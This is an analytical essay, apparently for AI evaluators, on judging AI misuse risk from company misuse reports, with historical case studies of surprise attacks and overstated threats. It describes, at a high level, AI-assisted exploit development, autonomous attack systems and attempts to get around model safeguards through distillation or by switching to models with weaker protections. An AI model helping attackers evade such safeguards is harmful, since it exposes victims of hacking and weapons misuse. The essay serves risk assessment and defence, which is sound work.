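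Google inferred AI's involvement from the exploit's code, with high confidence, but had not seen anyone ask a model for it. The code had textbook formatting, far more explanatory notes than a criminal would normally write, and an invented severity score. Google did not think the model was Gemini. A more careful criminal could have deleted the notes and the score, and investigators might then have assumed a person wrote the exploit. So even after this first case, nobody can tell how many earlier exploits came from AI.

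The September report described a criminal who broke into an organization's cloud computers and used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details from there. The campaign took less than six hours and compromised thousands of credentials, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity*. CyberInsider dates it to the second quarter of 2026, at most four and a half months after Google's February statement. An analyst who had treated the quiet months before February as trials in the rule of three would have been surprised by the attack.

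In November Google reported what it believes is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. Russian-speaking hackers had built a system that compared versions of widely used software from before and after each security fix to work out what the fix was for, then wrote an exploit and used it on computers that did not yet have the fix. Investigators learned of it from a server the hackers had left exposed, which also held data stolen from victims. Google did not disclose how many organizations the system had successfully attacked. Matthews notes that such tools often leave recognizable traces and that some of their exploits fail.

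Otto adds that Google counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If attackers were still exploiting 11 per month, each independently of the others, only about one month in 400 would have 22 or more. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the increase, but the count doesn't establish that AI caused it. Defenders may have got better at finding zero-days, and one group can exploit several related flaws.

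### Estimating the lag

The dates give a rough estimate of how long attackers take to use a capability after evaluators have measured it. Part of the apparent lag is publication delay.

| What Google reported | When it happened or Google found it | When Google reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software consulting a model in a live operation | June 2025 | November 5, 2025 |
| Malicious software that has Gemini write part of its code | September 2025 | February 12, 2026 |
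| Zero-day exploit probably developed with AI | By May 2026 | May 11, 2026 |
| AI agents stealing login details on a large scale | April to June 2026 | September 8, 2026 |
| AI finding and exploiting flaws with nobody directing it | By November 2026 | November 16, 2026 |

In the cases with known dates, Google took about two to five months to report. Others sometimes publish sooner. In July 2026, Microsoft described one technique used by a Russian espionage group, two months before Anthropic published its own account of the group.

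AI's ability to exploit software flaws was measured by 2024 at the latest, when Barnett and Thiergart cited a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, with better tools, exploited most instances of a common flaw. The first zero-day believed to come from AI became public in May 2026, roughly a year and a half to two and a half years later. But exploiting a known type of flaw in a benchmark is much easier than finding an unknown one in real software, and models improved a great deal in between. Much of the lag may therefore be the time models took to become good enough, with criminals adopting them soon afterward.

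Autonomous attacks spread faster once someone had shown how to carry them out, and within about a year they had reached every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated. It is safer for evaluators to assume they have months to prepare than years.

Estimates of how long attackers take to misuse a capability are biased toward short lags, because they include only capabilities that someone has already misused. Suppose attackers took 6, 12 and 18 months to misuse three capabilities, and have still not misused three others after two years. The average of the known lags is 12 months, but the average for all six is at least 18. Late detection biases the estimates the other way, since the first detected misuse is rarely the first, and the two errors may not cancel out.

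The lag would probably be longer for a harm that requires a laboratory. A hacker can try an exploit on a thousand computers in an afternoon and learn at once which attempts failed, whereas a failed experiment with a pathogen can take weeks and the experimenter may not know why it failed. The cyber record is therefore a poor basis for predicting when biological misuse would appear, but it does show that a reassuring report can go out of date within months.

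### No reported attacks with the strongest models

Anthropic's review of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 found only one case involving its Fable or Mythos models. It was a case of illicit distillation, which means secretly collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train another model to imitate it. The result seems encouraging because these models have the most dangerous capabilities, but Fable and Mythos need to be considered separately.

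Mythos is not available to the general public, so hardly any attackers have been able to try it. The lack of misuse is therefore expected whether or not the model would be devastating if attackers had it. The attempt rate in the calculation is close to zero, so the estimate should not change.

Fable has been on general sale only since June 9, 2026, with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and the review covered less than three months of that time. If people would have made two attempts a year, safeguards stopped nine in ten of them, and Anthropic detected half of the rest, seeing no misuse would lower the evaluator's 30% estimate only to 29.5%. Cybercriminals surely make far more attempts than that, so the absence of observed hacking misuse is stronger evidence. But it is mainly evidence that Fable is hard to misuse with its safeguards in place, and it has little bearing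 on what someone could do with the same model after removing them.

Two of Anthropic's cases help to choose among the explanations because they include evidence beyond the absence of misuse. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities through distillation. It gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results, and its employees turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. This is direct evidence that Fable's safeguards discouraged at least one determined user. It is also evidence that they moved the problem to other models without ending it.

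In the other case, a Russian-speaking criminal wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get access to the model, all of which failed. Anthropic does not explain why the criminal wanted the model, and reselling access can be profitable in itself. Still, the case shows that a lack of interest cannot explain the absence of reported misuse of unreleased models.

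Many attackers also didn't need a stronger model. In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 organizations, mostly connected with European politics, and got inside at least 14 of them. Like everyone else in Anthropic's cyber cases, the activist used models below Fable. None of these operations depended on an entirely new technique. Attackers who can get in through easy flaws have no reason to learn harder techniques, so the absence of those techniques is little evidence of whether they could learn them. If defenders use AI to fix the easy flaws, attackers may start to want stronger models.

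Distillation could also lead to misuse. Anthropic found in its own research that training on a frontier model's answers can help another model reach dangerous capabilities in hacking or biology, even when few of the answers concern those subjects. The safeguards do not carry over to the copy, so if one with Fable's abilities appeared, the months without observed misuse on Anthropic's platform would not indicate how people used it.

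### Why company reports are a selected sample

Nearly everything the public knows about AI misuse comes from companies that chose what to look for and what to publish. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel ones it found, not typical ones, so they can show that a kind of misuse happens but not how common it is. For example, two of the nine influence operations Anthropic reported involved a marketing firm, but this does not mean that marketing firms run two-ninths of such operations.

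Each company also sees only part of an attack. Anthropic can often watch people prepare a propaganda campaign, but once the campaign goes live it has to rely on outside research. A social media company sees the live campaign but not the preparation. According to CyberInsider, Google's September report drew on break-ins that its subsidiary Mandiant investigated, on its tracking of known hackers and on its own platforms' defences. Victims who never discovered a break-in, or could not afford investigators, are less likely to appear in it.

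AI companies can't see what people do with models they have downloaded and run themselves. The Russian-speaking hackers in Google's November report used such models alongside commercial ones. ITPro reports that a Chinese-linked group ran one on hijacked cloud computers while attacking American medical facilities. If the most cautious attackers prefer downloaded models, an AI company's records will mostly cover the less cautious attackers.

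Careless attackers are easier to catch, so a profile built from known cases would make attackers look more careless than they are. Iranian government hackers pasted a script into Gemini that contained the address of their control server and its encryption key, which helped Google Threat Intelligence Group disrupt their campaign. Investigators read about the Russian-speaking hackers' automated system on a server that its owners had failed to protect.

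Companies have their own reasons to publish or withhold reports of misuse. A firm that sells security products benefits when customers take hackers seriously. An AI developer can show that it is vigilant by describing misuse it stopped, but it might hesitate to describe misuse it failed to stop. The published reports can still be true, and much of their technical evidence is specific enough for other investigators to check, but the number of published cases is a bad measure of the amount of misuse. Before September 2026, as far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. That absence was mostly evidence of companies' publication habits, rather than of how little misuse there was.

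Broad claims that attackers are already using AI deserve the same care. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in September that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That is a sensible assumption for people planning network defenses, but it does not measure how many threat actors use AI, and "in some capacity" includes minor uses such as translating an email.

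Companies could make the absence of observed misuse more informative by measuring how much misuse they miss. Staff or contractors could imitate attackers on the live system without warning the people who monitor it. If the monitors caught 12 of 40 imitation attacks, they would have about a 30% chance of detecting attackers who behave like the testers. Real attackers with more patience or with stolen accounts might be harder to catch, so an evaluator should treat the figure as optimistic. It would still be better than a guess for one of the three numbers that the calculation needs.

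## Why surprise attacks succeed despite warnings

Better detection would give decision-makers more evidence of misuse, but they could still misread it or fail to act on it, and governments have done both. Official inquiries have examined four surprise attacks at length, and someone on the defending side had seen signs of each one beforehand.

### Pearl Harbor: signals and noise

On December 7, 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed about 2,400 people. A joint committee of Congress reported in July 1946 that American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages and that officials in Washington had expected war within days. On November 27 the Navy sent Admiral Husband Kimmel, commander of the Pacific Fleet, a "war warning" that listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets, but not Hawaii.

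Officers in Washington also had a clue about Hawaii. In September, Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. The codebreakers translated the request in October, but nobody sent it to Kimmel. After the attack it looked like preparation for bombing, but it had been one of many requests for news of ships in various ports, and some officers had taken it for mere thoroughness.

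In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the classic study of such a failure, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter calls clues that point to an attack "signals" and evidence that points elsewhere "noise." Anyone who reads the files today knows which clues mattered, but an analyst in 1941 did not. Much of the noise was also true. Many reports suggested that Japan would advance southward, and it did, attacking Malaya and the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter adds that the clues were spread across several agencies, that bureaucracy slowed some of them, and that secrecy kept others from people who needed them.

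People can dismiss a real warning because the innocent explanation is so often right. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Army radar operators in Hawaii detected a large formation of aircraft almost an hour before the first bombs fell. The officer on duty assumed they were American bombers, and some were in fact due from California that morning.

A general warning can also lead people to prepare for the wrong danger. Walter Short, the Army's commander in Hawaii, had received one too. He expected sabotage, so he parked his aircraft close together where guards could watch them, which made them easy to bomb. He told Washington that he had taken precautions against sabotage, and nobody there corrected him.

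### The fixed belief of 1973

On Yom Kippur, October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The Agranat Commission, an Israeli state inquiry, found that military intelligence had plenty of warning but misread it because of a belief that Israelis came to call "the concept". According to this belief, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

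The concept had begun as a sound conclusion from good sources. But in late 1972 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, decided on a limited war that did not require the aircraft. His army would cross the Suez Canal and stay under the protection of its anti-aircraft missiles. Israeli analysts kept judging his intentions by a condition he had dropped.

Israeli analysts then explained each new piece of evidence to fit the concept. They attributed the Egyptian troops gathering at the canal to an annual exercise. They supposed that Syria was massing tanks near the Golan Heights because it feared an Israeli strike, having just lost a dozen jets in an air battle. When the Soviet Union suddenly flew its advisers' families home, the analysts had no good explanation, but they still rated war unlikely. Each explanation was plausible on the assumption that Egypt was not ready to fight, so the growing evidence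 did not change their minds. A junior intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two reports arguing that the exercise was a cover for war, but his superior did not pass them on.

Egypt encouraged the mistake by announcing the exercise and by mobilizing so often that year that another mobilization looked routine. Deception is easier when the victim already believes something false, because the deceiver only has to reinforce that belief.

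An earlier false alarm had also made the people who were worried less persuasive. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, an influential article on such failures, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) notes that Israeli commanders had thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, had taken the May threat seriously, but no attack came. He lost credibility with the intelligence officers and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against them.

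The alarm in May may not have been false, because Sadat later said he had planned to attack then and postponed it. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim on the general problem that analysts who predict a war appear to have been wrong if the attacker calls it off after losing surprise.

Someone who dismisses every warning can also seem to have good judgement for a long time. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He would have been right about 96% of the time while failing to predict either world war.

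Late on October 5, a well-placed Egyptian source finally told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a large mobilization but refused to strike first, partly for fear of losing American support. The attack began on the afternoon of October 6, before most reservists could reach the front. The warning was clear, but it came too late for Israel to make full use of it. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses this war and Pearl Harbor to argue that military planners should not count on getting an unambiguous warning.

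### September 11 and divided information

The 9/11 Commission, which reported in 2004, examined the attacks in which al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. The government had strategic warning. On August 6, 2001, the CIA gave President George W. Bush a briefing titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", but it gave no time or place for an attack.

Different offices held more specific clues, but nobody put them together. The CIA learned in March 2000 that a suspected al-Qaeda member, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not ask for him to be added to a watchlist until August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that al-Qaeda might be sending students to American flying schools. In August, agents in Minnesota arrested a flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour had worried his instructors. FBI headquarters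 did not think there was enough evidence to seek a warrant for his laptop.

Dividing clues among offices can make an attack seem much less likely than the combined clues would suggest, as some invented numbers show. Suppose three offices each put the chance of an attack at 2%, and each has a different clue that is four times as likely to appear if an attack is coming. Each office should raise its estimate to about 8%, which may be too low to justify doing much. An analyst with all three clues should raise the estimate to 57% if the clues are independent. However, an analyst who receives everything from all three offices also receives all their false leads.

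### The plan that Israel had in hand

On October 7, 2023, Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, led thousands of attackers into southern Israel. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. No independent state inquiry has examined the failure to prevent the attack. *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a bill to create one passed its first vote in Israel's parliament by 65 to 50 on November 25, 2026, but needs three more readings.

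Most official findings so far come from organizations that investigated themselves and have reasons to spread the blame. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) reports that Shin Bet, the domestic security service, admitted its own failures but hinted at failures by politicians. The office of Benjamin Netanyahu, who was prime minister during the attack, complained that the agency's chief had not woken him that night.

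Israel had obtained Hamas's invasion plan in 2018 and a more detailed version, known as "Jericho Wall", in 2022. Ynet's *Jericho Wall* reports that most senior officers who discussed it saw it as a guide for building up Hamas's forces, and did not expect Hamas to carry it out soon. Some who studied it in the year before the attack did not know that Israel had discovered its core in 2018, so they could not tell how long Hamas had been working on it. Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff, said he first heard of the plan after the attack. The responsible regional command had prepared for a surprise attack by, at most, several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight places.

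Two or three junior officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them, a sergeant known as V., wrote to superiors shortly before the attack that it was "no longer a plan only on paper" (Hanauer and Connell, 2024, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*). A lieutenant colonel had replied to warnings from V., "It sounds imaginary to me."

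The attack seemed imaginary because of what Israeli leaders believed about Hamas. The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel* reports the army investigators' finding that leaders thought Hamas did not want a major war, the border fence would stop an invasion, and intelligence would give early warning of any attack. The belief in early warning protected the other two from doubt, because officers could assume that Hamas was planning nothing as long as no alert came.

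Hamas worked to maintain these beliefs. Zitun's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* describes how the group publicly sought a ceasefire while preparing to attack. In the month before the attack, it revived protests at the border, and its members used them as cover for placing explosives along the fence. Hamas then kept the border quiet for a day, which reassured Israeli commanders, and some left the area for the first time in weeks.

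Israeli analysts could reasonably have expected the consequences of an attack to deter Hamas, though they would have been wrong. Raed Saad, the Hamas commander who turned the idea into a detailed plan, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza. His leaders removed him from his post, according to Ynet.

Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes how Israeli officers explained away the last clues. In the hours before the attack, they learned of unusual movements among Hamas's rocket forces and of 45 newly activated SIM cards in Gaza. They dismissed the SIM cards because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time the year before. They also thought Hamas might be bracing for an Israeli strike because of leaks from a cabinet meeting about assassinating its leaders.

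If Hamas had feared a strike, it might well have activated phones and moved rockets. The five signs would then have had a single cause and together been little stronger evidence than one. With the numbers from the example above, five independent clues would raise a 2% estimate to 95%, while one would raise it to only 8%. So the officers had a reasonable innocent explanation, but they took few precautions in case it was wrong.

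At 3:03 a.m., Shin Bet told other security bodies that the signs could point to an attack. Senior commanders planned more aerial surveillance for the next day but left the 671 soldiers on the Gaza border at their normal level of readiness, partly because visible preparations might have revealed to Hamas how Israel was watching it. The fighting killed 157 of those soldiers. The army's investigators concluded that commanders could have raised readiness without exposing their sources, and that an officer who had all the information would probably have issued an alert. That conclusion is easier to reach knowing the outcome than it was that night.

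### Why every remedy has a cost

Governments usually reorganize their intelligence services after a failure like these. Betts argues that reorganizing cannot eliminate such failures, because evidence about an enemy's plans is ambiguous and reforms weaken over time. He also places most of the blame on leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He thinks the usual remedies are impractical for busy leaders or replace old problems with new ones. The table lists some of the remedies he considers, with a likely drawback of each.

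| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst case | Officials ignore dangers that seem unlikely | Constant alerts are expensive, and people stop responding |
| Let rival experts argue before the leader | One agency's belief goes unchallenged | A leader without expertise has to choose, and weak arguments gain support along with strong ones |
| Appoint a devil's advocate | Everyone agrees too quickly | People discount objections from someone whose job is to object |
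| Merge agencies | Clues lie in different offices | Fewer people form an independent opinion |

Remedies for intelligence failures can conflict. A rule to trust the analysts would have helped American officials in the 1974 Cyprus crisis, which a Senate committee found they misjudged partly because they paid attention to raw reports instead of the analysts' considered judgement. The same rule would have done harm in October 1973, when, Betts notes, officials disregarded warning signs because the finished analysis played down the chance of war.

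Betts is most persuasive about remedies that only change how readily people sound an alarm, such as assuming the worst case. Other remedies can make analysts better at telling real threats from harmless activity. If one analyst had put together the FBI's and CIA's clues in August 2001, the government could have worried more about the right people without becoming more suspicious of everyone. Such improvements have drawbacks too, and they will not prevent every surprise, but they could make surprises less frequent.

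### Poor information or poor judgement

Levite (1987), in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise*, questions the view that leaders usually have the evidence and misread it, which would mean that collecting more does little good. Levite compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when the American navy surprised the Japanese one, and attributes the difference mainly to information. In 1941 the Americans could read Japan's diplomatic messages, but these did not contain the plan for Pearl Harbor. By May 1942 they could read enough of the naval code to learn of the plan for Midway.

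Edwin Layton was the fleet's intelligence officer on both occasions. In early December 1941 he told Kimmel that he did not know where several of Japan's carriers were. In May 1942 he told Kimmel's successor, Chester Nimitz, roughly when and where they would appear. The first sighting of the carriers came nine days after his forecast, according to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway Five Intelligence Takeaways for Today* (2025). That was just long enough for Nimitz to repair the damaged carrier *Yorktown* and position three carriers for an ambush.

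The codebreakers had also tested their conclusion. Japanese messages referred to the target as "AF", and some officers in Washington doubted that this meant Midway. The Americans had the base on Midway announce by radio that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards they intercepted a message in which the Japanese reported that AF was short of fresh water.

In a 1989 review, Betts replied that the two cases are too different to settle the argument. By Midway the countries were already at war, so Nimitz had to work out where Japan would attack next, but he did not have to persuade anyone that it would attack. Before a war, leaders have to accept that peace is about to end, and acting on that belief can hurt them politically or even provoke the enemy. Golda Meir faced this problem on the morning of October 6, 1973.

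The Israeli cases support Betts, because in both Israel had much better information than Kimmel did. A panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman, which reviewed the army's investigations of October 7, concluded that the surprise did not result from a lack of information. Lappin (2025), in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, reports that the panel found proper analysis could and should have led to an alert. But Levite's point also applies to October 7. Israel had few spies in Gaza, and its eavesdroppers did not follow Hamas's lower-ranking commanders, who were among those who learned of the operation in the last hours before the attack. Israel knew how Hamas might attack but not when, and better information about the timing might have overcome its leaders' doubts.

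### What prevented attacks have in common

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, studied both attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed. He concludes that the key to prevention is precise tactical warning and leaders willing to listen to it, not more imagination or better analysis. Strategic warning is often plentiful before an attack, but it is too general to show leaders what to do, and it seldom persuades them to act.

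Two of his cases show the difference. In 1993 a group in New York planned to bomb the United Nations headquarters and two road tunnels, among other targets. The FBI had an informant inside the group, and agents arrested the plotters while they were mixing explosives. In 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed more than 200 people. The ambassador to Kenya had repeatedly told Washington that her embassy was too vulnerable and asked for a safer building. Officials in New York had information precise enough to arrest particular people, but officials in Washington had only a general warning, and acting on it would have meant paying for a new embassy when many other embassies were also at risk.

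Dahl has a good explanation for why leaders ignore strategic warnings, but his theory is hard to test on past failures. After almost any successful attack, an investigator can say that the warning was not precise enough or that leaders were not receptive enough. Before October 7, the warnings from V. were precise about the method and the target but not the date, so a critic could blame either the warnings or the people who received them. Researchers could test the theory better by rating how precise a warning is, and how receptive leaders are, before anyone knows whether an attack will succeed.

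Tactical warning can also come too late. Nine days was enough to repair a carrier but not to build one. Nimitz could use precise information because the Navy already had ships, codebreakers and a trusted intelligence officer. Decisions to build such capabilities have to rest on strategic warning, even if leaders dislike acting on it.

Because leaders are hard to persuade, Proctor treats persuasion as part of the analyst's job. In his view, an analyst who has reported a threat correctly has not finished until a decision-maker understands it. This standard would have made it harder for Siman-Tov's superior to file Siman-Tov's reports away. But analysts who are expected to persuade may also be tempted to exaggerate.

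### The attacks missing from the record

Studying only successful attacks can make failures look easier to avoid than they were. In at least two of the four cases, a junior officer or agent gave a warning that superiors did not act on. Whether leaders should heed such warnings depends on how often juniors give similar ones when no attack follows. Suppose an attack comes in one week out of 1,000 and someone always warns of it, but someone also gives such a warning in a fifth of ordinary weeks. Leaders who heeded every warning would respond to about 200 false alarms for each real attack. An inquiry would find only the accurate warning, because nobody holds inquiries into weeks without an attack.

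The record can also make surprise look unstoppable, because it probably omits any attacks that were called off when the attacker realized the other side was ready. Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, writes that every attempt at surprise at the start of a war in the twentieth century succeeded. If Israel's mobilization in May 1973 did help to deter Sadat, a list of attempts would leave out that success.

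Prevented terrorist attacks are easier to find because police arrest the plotters. Thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones but get less attention, according to War Room, a publication of the US Army War College. Dahl's appendix of unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets from 1987 to 2012 makes his evidence broader than a set of famous disasters. It is still not a fair sample of all plots, because informants can join talkative groups more easily than disciplined ones, and some plots collapse without the authorities ever hearing of them.

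*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) challenges the practice of sorting warnings into just successes and failures. That division can be too crude. The Navy's message of November 27, 1941, correctly warned Kimmel that war was close but directed his attention to the wrong part of the Pacific.

### Test results as strategic warning

When an AI company finds that a model could help novices make a dangerous pathogen, it has received only strategic warning. Dahl's findings suggest that such a result will seldom move leaders to act. His *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure: Why Warning Was Not Enough* (2023) extends this work to a threat that had no attacker.

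AI companies have sometimes done better than that, adding safeguards or restricting a model because of test results alone. They had advantages that Kimmel and Meir lacked. A company controls its own model, and protecting it costs less than mobilizing an army. Some companies had also published thresholds in advance, so their leaders had a starting point for deciding how to respond to a worrying result. Dahl's finding may apply more strongly to governments, which have to act on tests run by others, on products made by others.

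The most direct parallel with 1973 is the belief that a model only repeats public information. Like the Israeli concept, it began as a reasonable conclusion, because early models mostly offered what a patient person could find with a search engine. But someone who holds the belief firmly can explain away almost any new result. If a model outscores virologists, the answers must have been in published papers. If novices write better protocols with it, they could have found the same material more slowly. If hackers use it to break into a network, they used known techniques. Each explanation may be correct, just as Egypt did hold exercises.

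The belief can go out of date without any announcement, as the Israeli concept did when Sadat changed his aims. It also overlooks that help with public information can be dangerous. A novice may fail because the relevant facts are spread across 40 papers and the novice cannot tell which apply. A model that picks out the right facts adds no new ones but may remove the main obstacle. The belief is already hard to defend for hacking, because Google thinks criminals used AI to develop a zero-day exploit.

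An evaluator can guard against this by deciding before a test which result would count against the belief. For instance, someone who thinks a model adds nothing to a search engine could agree to drop that view if novices with the model do at least twice as well as novices with only the internet. Israeli analysts had a similar test in the concept, because the arrival of long-range aircraft would have changed their minds. But they did not list other events that should have changed their minds, such as the sudden departure of Soviet families.

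An evaluator who is sure that a model is dangerous can be just as rigid, dismissing every reassuring result as the product of poor elicitation. Sometimes that is the right explanation, as it was for GPT-4 Turbo's low first score on a hacking benchmark. But if no result could reassure the evaluator, further tests are pointless. Here too, it helps to decide beforehand how much elicitation is enough for a failure to count.

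Repeated warnings are also likely to be a problem. Companies release new models every few months, and each release can come with a warning that the model might help someone make a weapon. If safeguards prevent the harm, the warnings will look false, as Elazar's did after May 1973. A company can limit this problem by stating what it expects to happen both with and without the safeguards. Then a year without harm while the safeguards are in place does not count as a mistaken forecast.

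Information about AI misuse is also divided, perhaps more than intelligence was before the September 11 attacks. A company's testers know what its model can do, and its investigators know what some of its users ask for. Intelligence agencies may know which groups want a weapon. When an attacker moves between rival companies' models, each company sees only part of what the attacker does. Some of this information is kept separate for good reasons, as it was at Pearl Harbor and on the Gaza border. Details of a dangerous capability could help an attacker, and user data is private.

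The greatest difficulty may be that AI reduces tactical warning. Police learned of many of the plots they have stopped through an informant or a tip from someone the plotters had approached. A person who asks a model for advice instead of an accomplice involves fewer people who might report the plot. If the model runs on that person's own computer, the authorities may get no tactical warning at all and have only the results of earlier capability tests.

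## Warnings that overstated the threat

The United States badly overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s, and Iraqi weapons in 2002. In each case somebody eventually counted the weapons, so historians can measure the errors and trace their sources. Warnings about new technology are harder to assess because there is usually nothing to count.

### The bomber and missile gaps

In 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new long-range bomber, the Bison, at an air display in Moscow. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past in different formations, and observers thought they had seen at least 20. American analysts assumed there might be 40, since some bombers in any force are out of service. After the display, they raised their projection for mid-1959 from about 100 jet heavy bombers to between 700 and 800, as Garthoff recounts in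 *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 that it used as tankers.

The trick in Moscow can explain only part of this, because getting from 40 bombers to 700 also took an assumption about what Soviet leaders wanted. In the 1956 estimate, analysts admitted that their evidence was incomplete and that they had relied partly on their own judgement of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They then lowered their numbers after seeing photographs from U-2 spy planes and studying aircraft factories more closely. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by a White House aide, compares two successive estimates. In 1957 analysts expected 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers by 1960, and a year later they expected 100 to 200.

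By then they were worried about missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The table compares some American projections with later counts, using figures from Garthoff and from Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*.

| Date of estimate | What analysts projected | Projection | Later count |
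|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Intercontinental launchers by mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| September 1961 | Intercontinental launchers by mid-1963 | 75–125 | 91 |
| February 1960 | Medium- and intermediate-range launchers by mid-1961 | 250 | 709 at the peak in 1964 |
| October 1964 | Intercontinental launchers by mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |

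American analysts were right that the Soviets had a missile that could reach the United States. But it was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and around 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a better one. The analysts could watch the test flights, but they had no evidence of that decision.

In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts were now judging what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Senators suspected that the government had changed its method to get a more comfortable answer. But even the new estimate of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high.

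When the estimate came out, nobody had identified a Soviet launch site. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) records that the estimators decided not to treat the lack of firm evidence of deployment as evidence that nothing had been deployed. This was reasonable because so little of the country was under observation. Suppose the Soviets had built 18 launch complexes, enough for about 140 missiles. A search with a 5% chance of spotting each complex would find none about 40% of the time. With a 50% chance of spotting each complex, it would find none only about once in 260,000 searches.

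The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reported good satellite coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to contain missile sites, and at most five launch complexes. It cut the estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, and its forecast for mid-1963 turned out to be right. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented, expecting about 250 launchers by mid-1963.

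Doubting every warning would have been a poor remedy, because analysts were underestimating the missiles aimed at Europe and Asia while they overestimated those that could reach America. Garthoff attributes this to mirror-imaging, since American planners cared most about intercontinental weapons and assumed that Soviet planners did too. Later in the 1960s, the intercontinental forecasts became far too low because analysts assumed that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* faults them for missing how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the United States.

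Garthoff writes that the earlier estimates were biased toward the worst plausible case. Analysts believed that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean spending too much on defense. They overlooked the possibility that the Soviet Union would respond to whatever the United States built. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and as president he kept expanding the American force after learning that the gap did not exist.

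### Iraq in 2002

In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (October 2002), U.S. intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons and probably 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. Most of the agencies also thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After an American-led coalition invaded in March 2003, searchers found no such stockpiles. The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* calls these assessments "all wrong". The agencies were right about little except that some Iraqi missiles exceeded the permitted range.

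The commission did not blame analysts for suspecting Iraq. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, kept weapons programmes secret and obstructed United Nations inspectors. But analysts gradually came to presume that Iraq had the weapons, and in effect demanded proof that it did not. Some took contrary evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

For example, most US intelligence agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, partly because Iraq had made so little effort to keep the purchases secret.

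Between November 2002 and March 2003, UN inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in Iraq without finding a weapons stockpile. A failed search is less informative if a country may be hiding weapons, but it is still not evidence that the weapons exist. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a country has weapons and thinks any given search would miss them 80% of the time. A search that finds nothing should lower the analyst's estimate to about 88%, and five independent ones should lower it to about 75%. If the same hiding method defeats every search, the later ones add little, but they still should not raise the estimate.

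The agencies had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's programmes, though they conceded that they lacked specific information on many key aspects. This attitude came from an earlier mistake. In November 1990 they had seen no coordinated nuclear programme and judged that Iraq probably would not have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb. The commission found that this surprise influenced their assessments for years, so the earlier mistake helped lead them to overestimate the threat later.

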